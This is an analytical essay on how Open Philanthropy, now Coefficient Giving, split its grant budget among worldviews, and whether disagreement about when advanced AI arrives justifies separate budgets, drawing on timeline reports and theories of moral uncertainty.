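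Karnofsky and his board set aside 10% for straightforward charity because they felt uneasy about putting everything into ambitious and speculative work, and wanted a visible commitment to helping people in obvious ways. Credence had little to do with this decision.

Open Philanthropy funded AI work and pandemic work from the same long-termist part of its budget. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that diminishing returns mostly explain how Open Philanthropy divided money within a worldview, but explain much less of the division between worldviews. A committed long-termist thinks the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, and will always find a better use for the next dollar than helping people today, even if that means saving it for later. But the same person could easily fund both AI safety and biosecurity. Cotra's colleagues thought AI was probably the bigger problem,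 but expected their last dollar on it to do less good than a dollar for biosecurity.

### Facts, values and methods

Karnofsky's 2016 definition of a worldview covered more than moral beliefs. He described the uncertainty between worldviews as a mixture of empirical, moral and methodological uncertainty. Methodological uncertainty is uncertainty about how to reason, including how to handle uncertainty itself. He added that the three can be very hard to disentangle. Under this definition, a person's beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive could be part of a worldview.

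In 2018, Open Philanthropy had not decided whether such beliefs should have their own budgets. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had to consider how far to treat worldviews as "agents" with fundamentally different goals, who can trade with one another, and how far to treat them as different empirical beliefs. It could assign probabilities to empirical beliefs and handle them "in an expected-value framework". He thought it was unclear where moral views were truly incommensurable, and expected to settle on a compromise.

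A person might disregard animals because they believe that animals are not conscious in any way that matters. Karnofsky had concluded that no existing evidence could justify high confidence in that belief. A footnote to the same post shows that he still thought the default approach was the right way to handle uncertainty about it, and that he saw little place for a human-centred worldview based on it. So he did not think poor evidence alone was enough to give a factual belief its own bucket.

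The organisation's current statement relies much more on values. The 2018 post had three main worldviews, two of which differed over whether to count animals. Coefficient Giving now has four, and one concerned with preventing global catastrophes has replaced the long-termist one. In 2016, Karnofsky began with expected value and diminishing returns, then turned to people with irreconcilable values. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurable values the most compelling reason to diversify, and afterwards mentions expected value as a reason that would remain even if all values could somehow be measured on one scale. It sets each worldview's share by how credible that worldview seems overall, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

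Open Philanthropy's worldviews include factual beliefs, but its main argument for dividing its money into buckets depends on the point that "values aren't empirical facts", so people with the same evidence can reasonably keep disagreeing. That argument doesn't apply to two grantmakers who want the same things and disagree only about whether advanced AI will arrive by 2030.

Staff have not always been sure about the policy, even where it fits best. A critic asked whether Open Philanthropy would move money between farm animals and global health if its estimates of their cost-effectiveness came to differ by several orders of magnitude. Emily Oehlsen replied for the organisation that it was unsure whether to equalise the value of the last dollar spent in each area, as an averaging fund would, or keep its current approach.

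### Getting off before the end of the argument

Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the policy in less philosophical terms in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). He thought the internal logic of many causes is compelling but "a little bit totalizing". A fund that puts probabilities on different views of how much chickens matter and multiplies them out is likely to spend either everything or nothing on chickens, depending on numbers that are largely guesses. Berger wanted to be able to put some money behind a view without committing all of it.

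He knew this was not a rigorous argument but didn't consider that a devastating flaw, because, he said, "I just trust philosophy a little bit less." He preferred what Karnofsky had called cluster thinking. A cluster thinker still wants to do as much good as possible, but weighs several kinds of argument and rules of thumb against one another rather than letting one long chain of multiplication decide.

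Berger reserved buckets for cases where one consideration threatened to swamp all the others. He did not want one for every disagreement, because a common metric lets a fund notice, for instance, that health grants consistently do more good than education grants. A fund that diversified at every choice would end up copying the world's variety without any view of its own. He gave economic growth as an example. Open Philanthropy's research suggested that advocating for growth might do about as much good as GiveWell's top charities, so the fund could compare the two directly. If the estimate had been a million times higher, Berger might have wanted to give growth a fixed share, such as 20%, a number he said he had made up.

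Dividing money into buckets gives a fund some protection against its own worst guesses. The fund still has to decide how large the protected share should be, and a grantmaker could use the same reasoning to keep funding a favourite programme despite new evidence against it.

Berger also thought that the disagreement between the two halves of the organisation was "a lot less about different values and a lot more about epistemics", meaning how people ought to form beliefs. Cotra similarly said that near-termist staff did care about future people, and wanted to eradicate malaria partly because it would spare later generations. But they didn't want to follow the philosophical argument to the point where only existential risk counted. These accounts don't fit well with a defence of buckets based mainly on incommensurable values, and they make it easier to justify extending buckets to other disagreements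 about how to reason.

### Which of these reasons could cover a dispute about dates?

The problem of units seems at first to arise for timelines too, because the choice of unit changes which work looks better, as it did with the chickens. In the example, AI work yields 10 in the short world and 2 in the long one, and other work yields 1 and 4. If we measure value in dollars of AI work, a dollar of other work is worth 0.1 in the short world and 2 in the long one. The average is 1.05, so other work looks slightly better. If we measure value in dollars of other work, a dollar of AI work is worth 10 and 0.5. The average is 5.25, so AI work looks far better.

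But a dollar of AI work is a poor unit here because it does five times as much good in one world as in the other. Both camps can agree to use the example's original unit, which is worth the same in both worlds, and by that measure AI work comes out ahead. The two views of chickens have no such unit, because they disagree about what counts as good. So the objection that makes up most of Coefficient Giving's case does not apply to timeline camps that have the same values.

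The bargain between people who don't know who will be rich is also hard to apply to AI timelines. Karnofsky imagined people who would still disagree after learning everything, but if the short-timeline camp learned for certain that AI would arrive in 2060, it would want to spend the money as the long-timeline camp does.

The outlier principle could apply to dates, but it would seldom matter. At 50/50, a pandemic project that helps only in the long world beats AI work if it yields more than 12 units per dollar there, which is three times the normal yield. An averaging fund would therefore pay for such exceptional projects without a special rule. In Karnofsky's example, by contrast, a project to help people had to be 2,500 times better than normal to match the alternative. The principle matters more to a fund that is nearly certain of an early date. At 95% credence in the short world, the pandemic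 project would need to yield 192 units per dollar, or 48 times the normal yield, to match AI work. But such a fund could hardly call the long world "highly plausible", and Karnofsky meant the principle for cases where both worldviews are.

Diminishing returns and the practical benefits do apply to uncertainty about when AI will arrive. A fund that expects AI by 2029 might still want to keep a few biosecurity specialists, who could expand the programme if AI hadn't arrived by then. But an averaging fund can include the value of keeping them in its calculation. There is also an administrative case for some fixed budgets, since specialists can't compare every grant with everything else the organisation might fund. This favours a budget for an area such as biosecurity, which the fund could set by averaging over timelines, but it doesn't require a separate budget for people who expect AI in the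 2050s.

Of Open Philanthropy's reasons, doubt about methods is the most likely to apply to AI timelines. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a fact, but part of their disagreement is about how much anyone can infer from thin evidence on AI-driven research. If a fund averages their probabilities, a sceptic could complain that it has already accepted the kind of forecast in dispute. This complaint is weaker than it was for chickens, because someone who distrusts a confident forecast of AI's arrival can usually give a wider one, with more probability on late dates, and the fund can include it in the average. Karnofsky's footnote on animal consciousness also counts against giving a factual belief its own bucket just because the evidence is poor. The complaint would be stronger if forecasters had no defensible way to choose the wider probabilities.

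Berger's reasoning could also apply to uncertainty about when advanced AI arrives. He worried about guesses that redirect a whole budget, and the fund with constant returns did switch all its money when its credence crossed 18%. But he wanted buckets for cases where one consideration far outweighs the rest, and in the example AI work is only 2.4 times as good as other work on average. That is close to his case of economic growth, where he was content to use a common metric. His reasoning would give a fund a stronger case for protecting its pandemic budget if the fund estimated that AI work was thousands of times better and that estimate depended on a number nobody could defend.

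## How have Open Philanthropy's buckets dealt with disagreement about AI timelines?

None of the buckets that Open Philanthropy described in 2018, or the four worldviews that Coefficient Giving uses today, is based on an AI timeline. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also considered separate buckets for people who trust one long chain of reasoning and people who weigh many arguments together, and it thought a bucket could be as narrow as reducing pandemic risk. But it did not propose separate buckets for early and late AI timelines.

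Beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive still affected the budget. Within the part that also paid for pandemic work, a few leaders and grantmakers chose what to fund based on how likely they thought AI was to arrive early.

### A 10% chance within twenty years

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on AI anyway, but that this belief was important for giving AI as high a priority as he planned. The figure came from conversations with technical advisers. The three he had talked to most were Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that they were close friends, fairly junior, and not a representative sample of researchers. Participants in an online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), quoted both passages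 as evidence of what the organisation had believed.

In the running example, with diminishing returns, a fund that ruled out the short world would put 33% of its money into AI work. Giving the short world a 10% chance would raise that to 43%. AI would be a focus area either way, but the 10% chance would make it a larger one.

One person's estimate could have this effect because Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. Cotra said in 2021 that the 10% figure had helped justify extra attention to AI from senior staff. The public record does not show how much funding resulted from it.

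In the 2018 update, Karnofsky used the organisation's views on AI to argue for a larger long-termist share. If those views were correct, he wrote, the present was a somewhat unusual opportunity to improve the long-run future, which strengthened the long-termists' claim under a fairness agreement. He also argued that the future could be very large and that other donors neglected such work. The long-termist share also covered biosecurity, and perhaps efforts to prevent war between major powers, so a belief that AI might come early may have increased the money available for other risks too.

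### The timeline reports

By early 2019, Open Philanthropy expected to increase its giving greatly and had to decide which worldviews and focus areas would grow most. Cotra recalled that AI timelines felt like the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget. Karnofsky gave another motive for the reports in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021). The long-termist team was already making very large decisions on the hypothesis that AI might transform the world this century, but its reasons existed only in conversations and scattered documents. Karnofsky thought it unhealthy to make such a bet without writing the case down in a form that sceptics could criticise, so the reports were partly a check on a decision the organisation was already acting on.

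In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year. Cotra used biological quantities as guides, including the size of the human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and the computation in the whole of evolution. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Cotra's median date was 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

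In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method in Cotra's report but still found it useful, though not as a precise forecast. In November 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could also sympathise with someone who said 40–50% by 2036. A fund that took that range seriously could justify quite different budgets without rejecting anything in the report.

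Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2021 report that relied less on the details of AI research and implied later dates than Cotra's. A second report, published in early 2023, implied earlier dates than Cotra's because it modelled how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative, which her 2020 model left out. Someone who helped build Davidson's model recalled that the basic version existed by December 2021. The organisation therefore had at least three internal approaches that gave different answers, but outsiders mostly remember the 2050 median.

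According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, though most of the assumptions that Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up. If the reports guided the budget, they probably led Open Philanthropy to give too little weight to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early. No public document links either Cotra's or Davidson's work to a particular change in the budget.

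In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One of the six winning essays argued from market interest rates, which did not seem to reflect any expectation of transformative AI. Yudkowsky later complained that all the money had gone to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk, while events had moved the other way. The judges had said that they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, so the prizes are weak evidence of what they believed. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked how the contest had changed the organisation's views. The public record does not show that it altered any budget.

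### Did the 2050 forecast control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that received grants from Open Philanthropy. He started the 2025 discussion because he believed that people with long timelines and low estimates of risk had controlled the funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on the thinking in Cotra's report and in another that put the risk from AI at about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had held real power over large sums before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

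A researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy funding agreed that "30 years, and about a 10% chance of ruin" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. But the researcher thought those views made little difference to technical grants, because grantmakers almost always want to prepare for AI arriving early, when they can most easily influence the outcome. Another participant believed that most AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, and that planning only for AI more than 30 years away would have changed the programme massively.

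The person who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, also replied that he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and checking that it was funding the best options for each case. He compared himself to a financial trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the purchase but does not need a full probability distribution over its future price.

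These are recollections, some from people defending their own decisions, and nobody in the discussion went through the grants one by one. They do fit the organisation's public statements from 2016, which gave the possibility of AI by 2036 as a reason to act. Yudkowsky's critics showed that people who mostly expected later dates still gave early ones weight in their decisions, but he wanted to know whether people who expected early dates controlled any money. A bucket gives them that control, whereas an averaging fund only gives their hypothesis weight, and Open Philanthropy seems to have relied mainly on the second approach.

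Karnofsky thought that giving more control to people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. Some also treated the amount spent as a measure of success. He said he would not wish for more of that attitude even if transformative AI were now a year away.

The early history of the field gives him some support. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that shortages of talent and strategic clarity limited AI safety funding at first. One success he describes is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for AI safety careers. The project's first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A camp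 that expected AI within three years would have had little reason to make that grant. However, the example comes from the organisation's own list of successes and gives little information about urgent projects that the organisation turned down.

### What one house view leaves out

Outsiders who wanted to know Open Philanthropy's timeline had a report that gave a median, but no similar account of what each grantmaker believed. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance there, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. He added that even the AI staff disagreed a good deal about which grants were good enough to recommend, and that they had never decided by majority vote.

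One participant in the Yudkowsky discussion remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because they feared other actors would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The anecdote is unverified, but if it is right, the published forecasts left out a view held by people close to the organisation.

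An Open Philanthropy employee also once declined to give the researcher quoted above an opinion, because the employee did not want grantees to shape their work around it. That precaution makes sense, but it leaves applicants to guess from the published reports, and Yudkowsky's experience suggests that some will assume they have to address a 2050 forecast. Separate timeline buckets would at least have shown applicants that the organisation took more than one date seriously, and told them who was responsible for each.

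A median date can also leave out the belief that matters most to a decision. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that AI able to do most scientific work might be 30 years away or only a few. He considered it urgent because progress might become extremely fast once AI got near that level. If society could adapt to each change as it came, he would be tempted to work on other problems. Two colleagues who both expected AI in 2045 might therefore disagree about how much to spend on it now because one expected a sudden change and the other a gradual one, yet timeline buckets defined only by dates would group them together.

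### Where the money has gone since 2024

Open Philanthropy disbursed about $350 million in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*. In 2025, under its new name, it directed over $1 billion. Berger's letter gives figures for technical AI safety but no full breakdown by cause. The organisation's news page describes another large change, in its support for GiveWell's recommended charities.

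| Budget | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025 | Better AI made experiments more useful, and money and talent had become the main limits on progress |
| GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 | $175m, later raised to $1bn | Donors will probably give much more in future, and charities can fill gaps now and prepare to use it |

Berger says that the technical safety team rose to the urgency of the moment, so timelines may have contributed to the first increase. But his main explanation is that money could achieve more. Capable models had made it easier to test safety methods, and the team invited applications for a detailed list of research topics, which helped it make more than 200 grants. In the running example, this corresponds to a rise in the yield of AI work, which would have led a fund to spend more even if its timeline had stayed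 the same.

Most of the organisation's growth also went to areas other than technical AI safety. Total giving rose by over half, or at least $333 million, to more than $1 billion, and technical AI safety accounted for $111 million of the increase. Some of the rest may have gone to AI policy, which the letter does not count separately. Over $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, and donors can choose to support a single fund. Their preferences may therefore change a budget even if the staff's beliefs about AI stay the same.

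The $825 million added for GiveWell's recommendations is more than five times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a plan to grow to several times its present scale, after making $418 million of grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving calls its increase a one-off surge and does not attribute it to an AI timeline. AI may have played an indirect part, since Berger expects the AI boom to create a wave of new philanthropy. Someone who thought AI would arrive in 2029 might also prefer to give the money away quickly, but Coefficient Giving's explanation does not show that it reasoned this way.

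Coefficient Giving's closest equivalent to a short-timeline bucket is a team led by Claire Zabel. Early in 2025, the organisation set a goal of being able to respond faster if advanced AI turned out to be near. As of March 2026, Zabel was hiring staff for this work and sorting through potentially useful projects. Berger did not announce a reserved share of the budget for it. He described the wider AI programme as diversified, with support for work that seems good "across many different futures", and said the organisation was looking for ways to act with greater urgency across its portfolios.

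For years he had thought that AI progress would probably slow down, but his expectations had changed, and he was struck by how much better people with short timelines had predicted events. Yet he warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. If the two conflicted, he preferred this longer-term growth to spending more immediately. The plan is sensible if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, but if it arrives before the end of 2028, many of those organisations will be very new when they are needed most.

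The letter gives less detail about how timelines affect work on other risks. Berger praises the biosecurity team's plan against engineered pandemics, which combines protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that are harder to contaminate, systems that detect any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Some of these could be ready soon and others need years of development, but he does not say whether shorter timelines have changed the balance between them. He also gives no total for biosecurity spending, so readers cannot tell from the letter whether the organisation's growing concern about AI has raised or lowered that budget.

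Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report with the 5% estimate, left in 2025, as did Cotra and Davidson. Berger said rebuilding an AI research team was a possible priority, mainly to help turn outside research into grant plans.

### A hedge that nobody chose

Coefficient Giving's structure protects other work from changes in its leaders' timelines, though it adopted that structure for different reasons. In 2018, Open Philanthropy explained that it set a budget for each area and left most choices to specialists, who need fairly stable budgets to plan. When it decided that an area's budget should change, it expected to make the change gradually over several years, especially if it was a cut.

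Suppose the fund in the running example raises its credence in the short world from 15% to 55%. With diminishing returns, it should cut other work from $53 million to $27 million. If it instead closes a third of the remaining gap each year, other work gets $44 million in the first year and $38 million in the second. The gradual cut lets a pandemic team finish projects it has started, and the fund keeps most of its experts in case the new forecast is wrong. But if the forecast is right, the fund will have been slow to fund AI work in the years when that work was most valuable.

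Separate teams can also hold different views about when advanced AI will arrive. A biosecurity officer who doubts that it is near can fund a vaccine platform that will take eight years, while a colleague funds AI research that has to be useful within two years, and neither has to persuade the other. The result resembles two timeline buckets, although the organisation has only hired people to work on different problems and trusted their judgement.

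But nobody chose the size of this hedge. The budgets depend on the credence given to each worldview, past commitments, which specialists the organisation managed to hire, and what donors will accept. For instance, Muehlhauser reported that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, a constraint unrelated to timelines. A biosecurity budget set this way might be far too large or too small as a hedge against advanced AI arriving late.

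Organisations that advise people can change direction more easily than grantmakers can. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. A main reason it gave was that AGI might arrive by 2030. It could keep its older advice on other problems online while its staff produced new work on AI. A grantmaker that made the same choice would have to stop funding organisations that depend on it, and could not quickly rebuild them if AI came late. Karnofsky had made a similar move in 2023, when he narrowed his own work to AI while Open Philanthropy continued with its other causes.

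Separate budgets give less protection if the staff all come to share the same forecast. If every team at Coefficient Giving expected transformative AI by 2029, the biosecurity team would still have its money but little reason to spend it on anything that took until 2034.

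## Do the arguments for splitting money under moral uncertainty apply to a question of fact?

Open Philanthropy divided money among worldviews for years. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out that donors already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no established theory of moral uncertainty recommends it, and they try to supply one that does. If their reasons also hold for disagreements about facts, camps that disagree about when advanced AI will arrive might have a claim to separate budgets even where averaging scores better.

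Kaczmarek and his co-authors start from a case called Torn Up. Jane is about to give away a fortune. According to one moral theory she finds plausible, she should buy deworming pills for children in distant countries; according to another, she should support soup kitchens near her home. She cannot work out which theory is right. They think she should divide the money according to her credences. Under their rule, Proportionality, someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of their resources in line with that theory.

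### Averaging over moral theories

The most popular rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. Under this rule, a decision-maker weights each theory's score for an action by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. This is expected-value integration with moral theories in place of arrival dates. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule for cases where the theories give numerical scores that are comparable with one another. Ord also advises planners to hedge against early AI.

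Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory and 40% in the soup-kitchen theory, and each theory rates a dollar for its own favourite five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If Jane gives d% of her money to deworming, the deworming theory scores her choice at 5d + (100 − d), or 100 + 4d. The soup-kitchen theory scores it at d + 5(100 − d), or 500 − 4d. The expected score is

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

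which keeps rising as money moves to deworming. Jane should therefore give deworming everything, for an expected score of 340. A 60/40 split scores only 308.

This is the same result as in the running example with constant returns, where the averaging fund spent its whole budget on AI work. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat it as evidence against the rule. Someone who trusts the arithmetic could equally treat it as evidence against the intuition about Jane, so Kaczmarek and colleagues need another reason to prefer the split.

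### What happens if nobody makes a deal?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine that each moral theory has a representative and that the representatives negotiate over what the person will do. They predict the outcome with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It measures how much each theory would gain from a possible action compared with the disagreement point, which is what happens if the representatives make no deal. With two theories, they agree on the action a that maximises

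(u1(a) − u1(d))^p1 × (u2(a) − u2(d))^p2

where u1 and u2 are the theories' scores, d is the disagreement point, and p1 and p2 are the credences. Because the formula multiplies the gains, it favours deals that give something to both sides. With equal credences, gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6.

The negotiation inside Jane's head is imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen without a deal, and the theorist has to choose an outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing, the worst available result for each theory, and a lottery that picks which theory to follow, with each theory's chance equal to the person's credence in it.

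The choice can move a lot of money. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory is so risk-averse that it values a guaranteed 36% of the money as much as a 60% chance of all of it. If failing to reach a deal means a lottery for all the money, the health theory's representative will concede a lot to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and the health charities will end up with about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

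Lloyd's own proposal treats the theories as property owners. Each one starts with a share of the person's money and working time in proportion to the person's credence in it, and can spend that share or trade it. For example, a theory that places a high value on climate researchers could buy more of the person's working hours from a theory that places more value on money for health charities. The 2025 paper builds on this idea in its Moral Marketplace Theory, which uses a version of Nash's formula without the exponents to choose between possible deals. If there is no deal, each theory spends its own share. The deworming and soup-kitchen theories have nothing to offer each other, so Jane divides her money 60/40.

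Proportionality alone can waste everything, as a case called Procreation shows. Jane is now split equally between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. One theory wants her to fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme. If each spends half the money, the effects cancel out. But both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The paper gives total utilitarianism the score 10f − 10c + 3m and anti-natalism the score −10f + 10c + 3m. Without a deal both scores are zero, so the best deal maximises

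(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

The product is largest when all the money goes to malaria, which gives each theory a score of 3. The marketplace therefore starts with proportional shares but departs from them when every theory would gain. In an older idea, the moral parliament, delegates vote instead of trading, and some software for dividing budgets builds on it.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their own version of bargaining inferior to averaging, though the 2025 paper quotes a later, milder verdict that it is not clearly inferior. One of their complaints is that the formula can rank dividing a budget 60/40 and tossing a weighted coin for all of it equally. They doubt that people who want to divide the money would be just as happy with the coin.

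They also found that the result depends on which decisions a bargain covers. Suppose one theory gives great weight to where a donation goes and little to a separate life-and-death choice, while the other does the reverse. If one bargain covers both decisions, each theory's preference prevails on the decision it gives more weight. If each decision has its own bargain, the formula recommends a coin toss for each. Kaczmarek and his co-authors reply that a person should consider together all the decisions they can make together. A foundation that sets its whole budget once a year could follow that advice fairly easily.

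### Dates have a common scale

To defend bargaining, the 2025 paper has to explain why people should handle moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. Its main reason is that moral theories may share no scale. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but one moral theory may only sort actions into permitted and forbidden, while another only ranks outcomes as better or worse. If the two have no common unit, their verdicts cannot be averaged. The paper also calls it more natural to look for the best compromise between conflicting moral theories than for the best gamble on which is true. It presents these as reasons to take an alternative to averaging seriously, and does not claim to have refuted averaging.

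Camps that share the same values and disagree only about how likely each AI arrival date is have a common scale, because both can count the same lives.

Bargaining also ignores information that matters when there is a common scale. Under Nash's formula, multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten changes nothing, which is an advantage if the size of scores can't be compared across theories. But suppose the fund in the running example learns that all its work in the short world saves ten times as many lives as it had thought. AI work there now yields 100 units per dollar instead of 10, and other work yields 10 instead of 1. The expected value of AI work rises from 6 to 51 units per dollar, and that of other work from 2.5 to 7. Two buckets set by credence would stay at $50 million each.

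Lloyd discusses the same objection for moral theories. If a person moves their credence from one theory to a version that gives every moral difference a hundred times the weight, the property rights approach still splits their money the same way. Lloyd prefers to answer that such comparisons between moral theories are impossible. A fund that counts lives can't give that answer, because it measures the stakes in the same unit whenever AI arrives.

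The argument from compromise is also weaker for dates. If the deworming theory is true, Jane wastes, by its standards, the 40% she gives to soup kitchens. Similarly, a fund wastes much of its long-timeline bucket if AI arrives in 2028. Jane's split is attractive only if her moral theories are enough like people with conflicting aims, each of whom deserves some say, and it is hard to see why this would apply to dates. A fund that puts little money into the long-timeline camp's projects acts on a probability that the camp thinks is wrong, but it doesn't override the camp's values.

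In Lloyd's model, each representative is certain that its own theory is true. Few forecasters are that certain about when advanced AI will arrive, and even Kokotajlo's March forecast spread over decades. A representative who was certain that it would arrive in 2028 would misstate his view, and one who used his whole forecast would already be averaging over dates within a single bucket.

### Hedging and matching bets

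Philosophers often use a case called Miners to show how uncertainty about facts should affect a choice. Floodwater is rising, and 100 miners are all in one of two shafts. You think each shaft is equally likely. If you block the shaft they are in, all of them live, but if you block the other one, they all drown. If you block neither, 10 die. Blocking either shaft therefore saves 50 miners on average, while leaving both open saves 90. You should leave both open, even though you know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

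Proportionality rules out leaving both shafts open, because it gives resources only to actions that are best according to at least one of the competing views. Half-blocking a shaft doesn't help, so the closest proportional rule is a lottery between blocking A and blocking B, which loses 40 more miners on average than leaving both open.

A fund with strict timeline buckets can make the same mistake. In the running example, both camps turned down the project with the highest average yield. They would agree to fund it if they could make deals, but deals would not help if AI work and other work were the only options. With constant returns, moving money in either direction would make one camp worse off by its own forecast, so the camps would keep their equal shares and the fund would still lose 29% of its expected value.

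Matching money to probabilities also loses in a simple repeated bet. Imagine a machine that produces a red ball 60% of the time and a black ball 40% of the time. A player receives a new dollar each round, and whatever they place on the right colour doubles. Placing the whole dollar on red returns an average of 0.6 × $2, or $1.20. A player who puts 60 cents on red and 40 cents on black gets back $1.20 when red comes up and 80 cents when black does, an average of $1.04. After 1,000 rounds the first player can expect about $1,200 and the second about $1,040. The player who always backs red comes out behind only if black wins more than half the rounds. (Someone who had to stake all their past winnings each time would need more caution, since one black ball would leave them with nothing.)

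Lloyd, who defends proportional division between moral theories, thinks proportional responses to factual uncertainty look like a bias. He cites research finding that savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. He says his intuition about dividing money between moral theories survives reflection far better than any such intuition about facts.

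But one of Lloyd's arguments favours the timeline camps. Over a long series of die rolls, maximising expected winnings is almost certain to beat any other policy, because good and bad luck even out. Moral errors do not, since a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of the same kind. Errors about AI's arrival date would not even out either, because AI will arrive at most once and the value of hundreds of grants depends on that date. A defender of timeline buckets could therefore object that the game with the coloured balls is a poor model.

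MacAskill and Ord give an example that does not rely on repetition. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. The digit is already settled, but someone who hasn't worked it out should give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10%, so the bet is worth $1 to them. Expected value seems to give the right price even though there is only one digit and it does not depend on chance.

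A fund might still hesitate, because losing a dollar matters little, while a wrong guess about AI could ruin most of its work. That is a worry about risk, which the fund would have even if everyone shared the same moral theory, so an argument about moral disagreement doesn't address it. The fund needs an argument about risk.

### Should both kinds of uncertainty get the same treatment?

MacAskill and Ord reject the idea that moral uncertainty needs special rules. People can sort uncertain claims in many ways, such as by whether they are about biology, and the sorting does not normally change how they should make decisions. They argue that it would be arbitrary for moral claims to be the one exception. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, quoted in the 2025 paper, calls unnecessary differences in treatment "inelegant and undermotivated".

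MacAskill and Ord also describe a moral counterpart to Miners. Susan, a doctor, has a drug that could save a dying woman, a dying chimpanzee or both. Giving all of it to the woman produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving all of it to the chimpanzee produces 100 for the chimpanzee, and dividing it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a person's or not at all. Dividing the drug is worth 98 if the chimpanzee's welfare counts equally and 49 if it doesn't count, an average of 73.5, while each of the other choices averages 50. She should therefore divide it, just as the rescuers in Miners should leave both shafts open.

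The calculation works because both views appear to value the woman's welfare equally, which gives them a common unit. Lloyd denies that similar pairs of theories agree even about humans, because one would sometimes treat a human badly to benefit animals and the other never would. But if MacAskill and Ord are right, a funder could average over some moral disagreements too, so a dispute's being moral would not be enough reason to use separate buckets.

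MacAskill, Ord and Tarsney start from the use of expected value under factual uncertainty and argue for using it under moral uncertainty too. One could try to reverse their analogy and argue that if moral disagreement deserves separate budgets, and both kinds of uncertainty deserve the same treatment, then disagreement about dates deserves separate budgets as well. But anyone who wants separate moral budgets because moral theories share no scale has a reason to treat dates differently.

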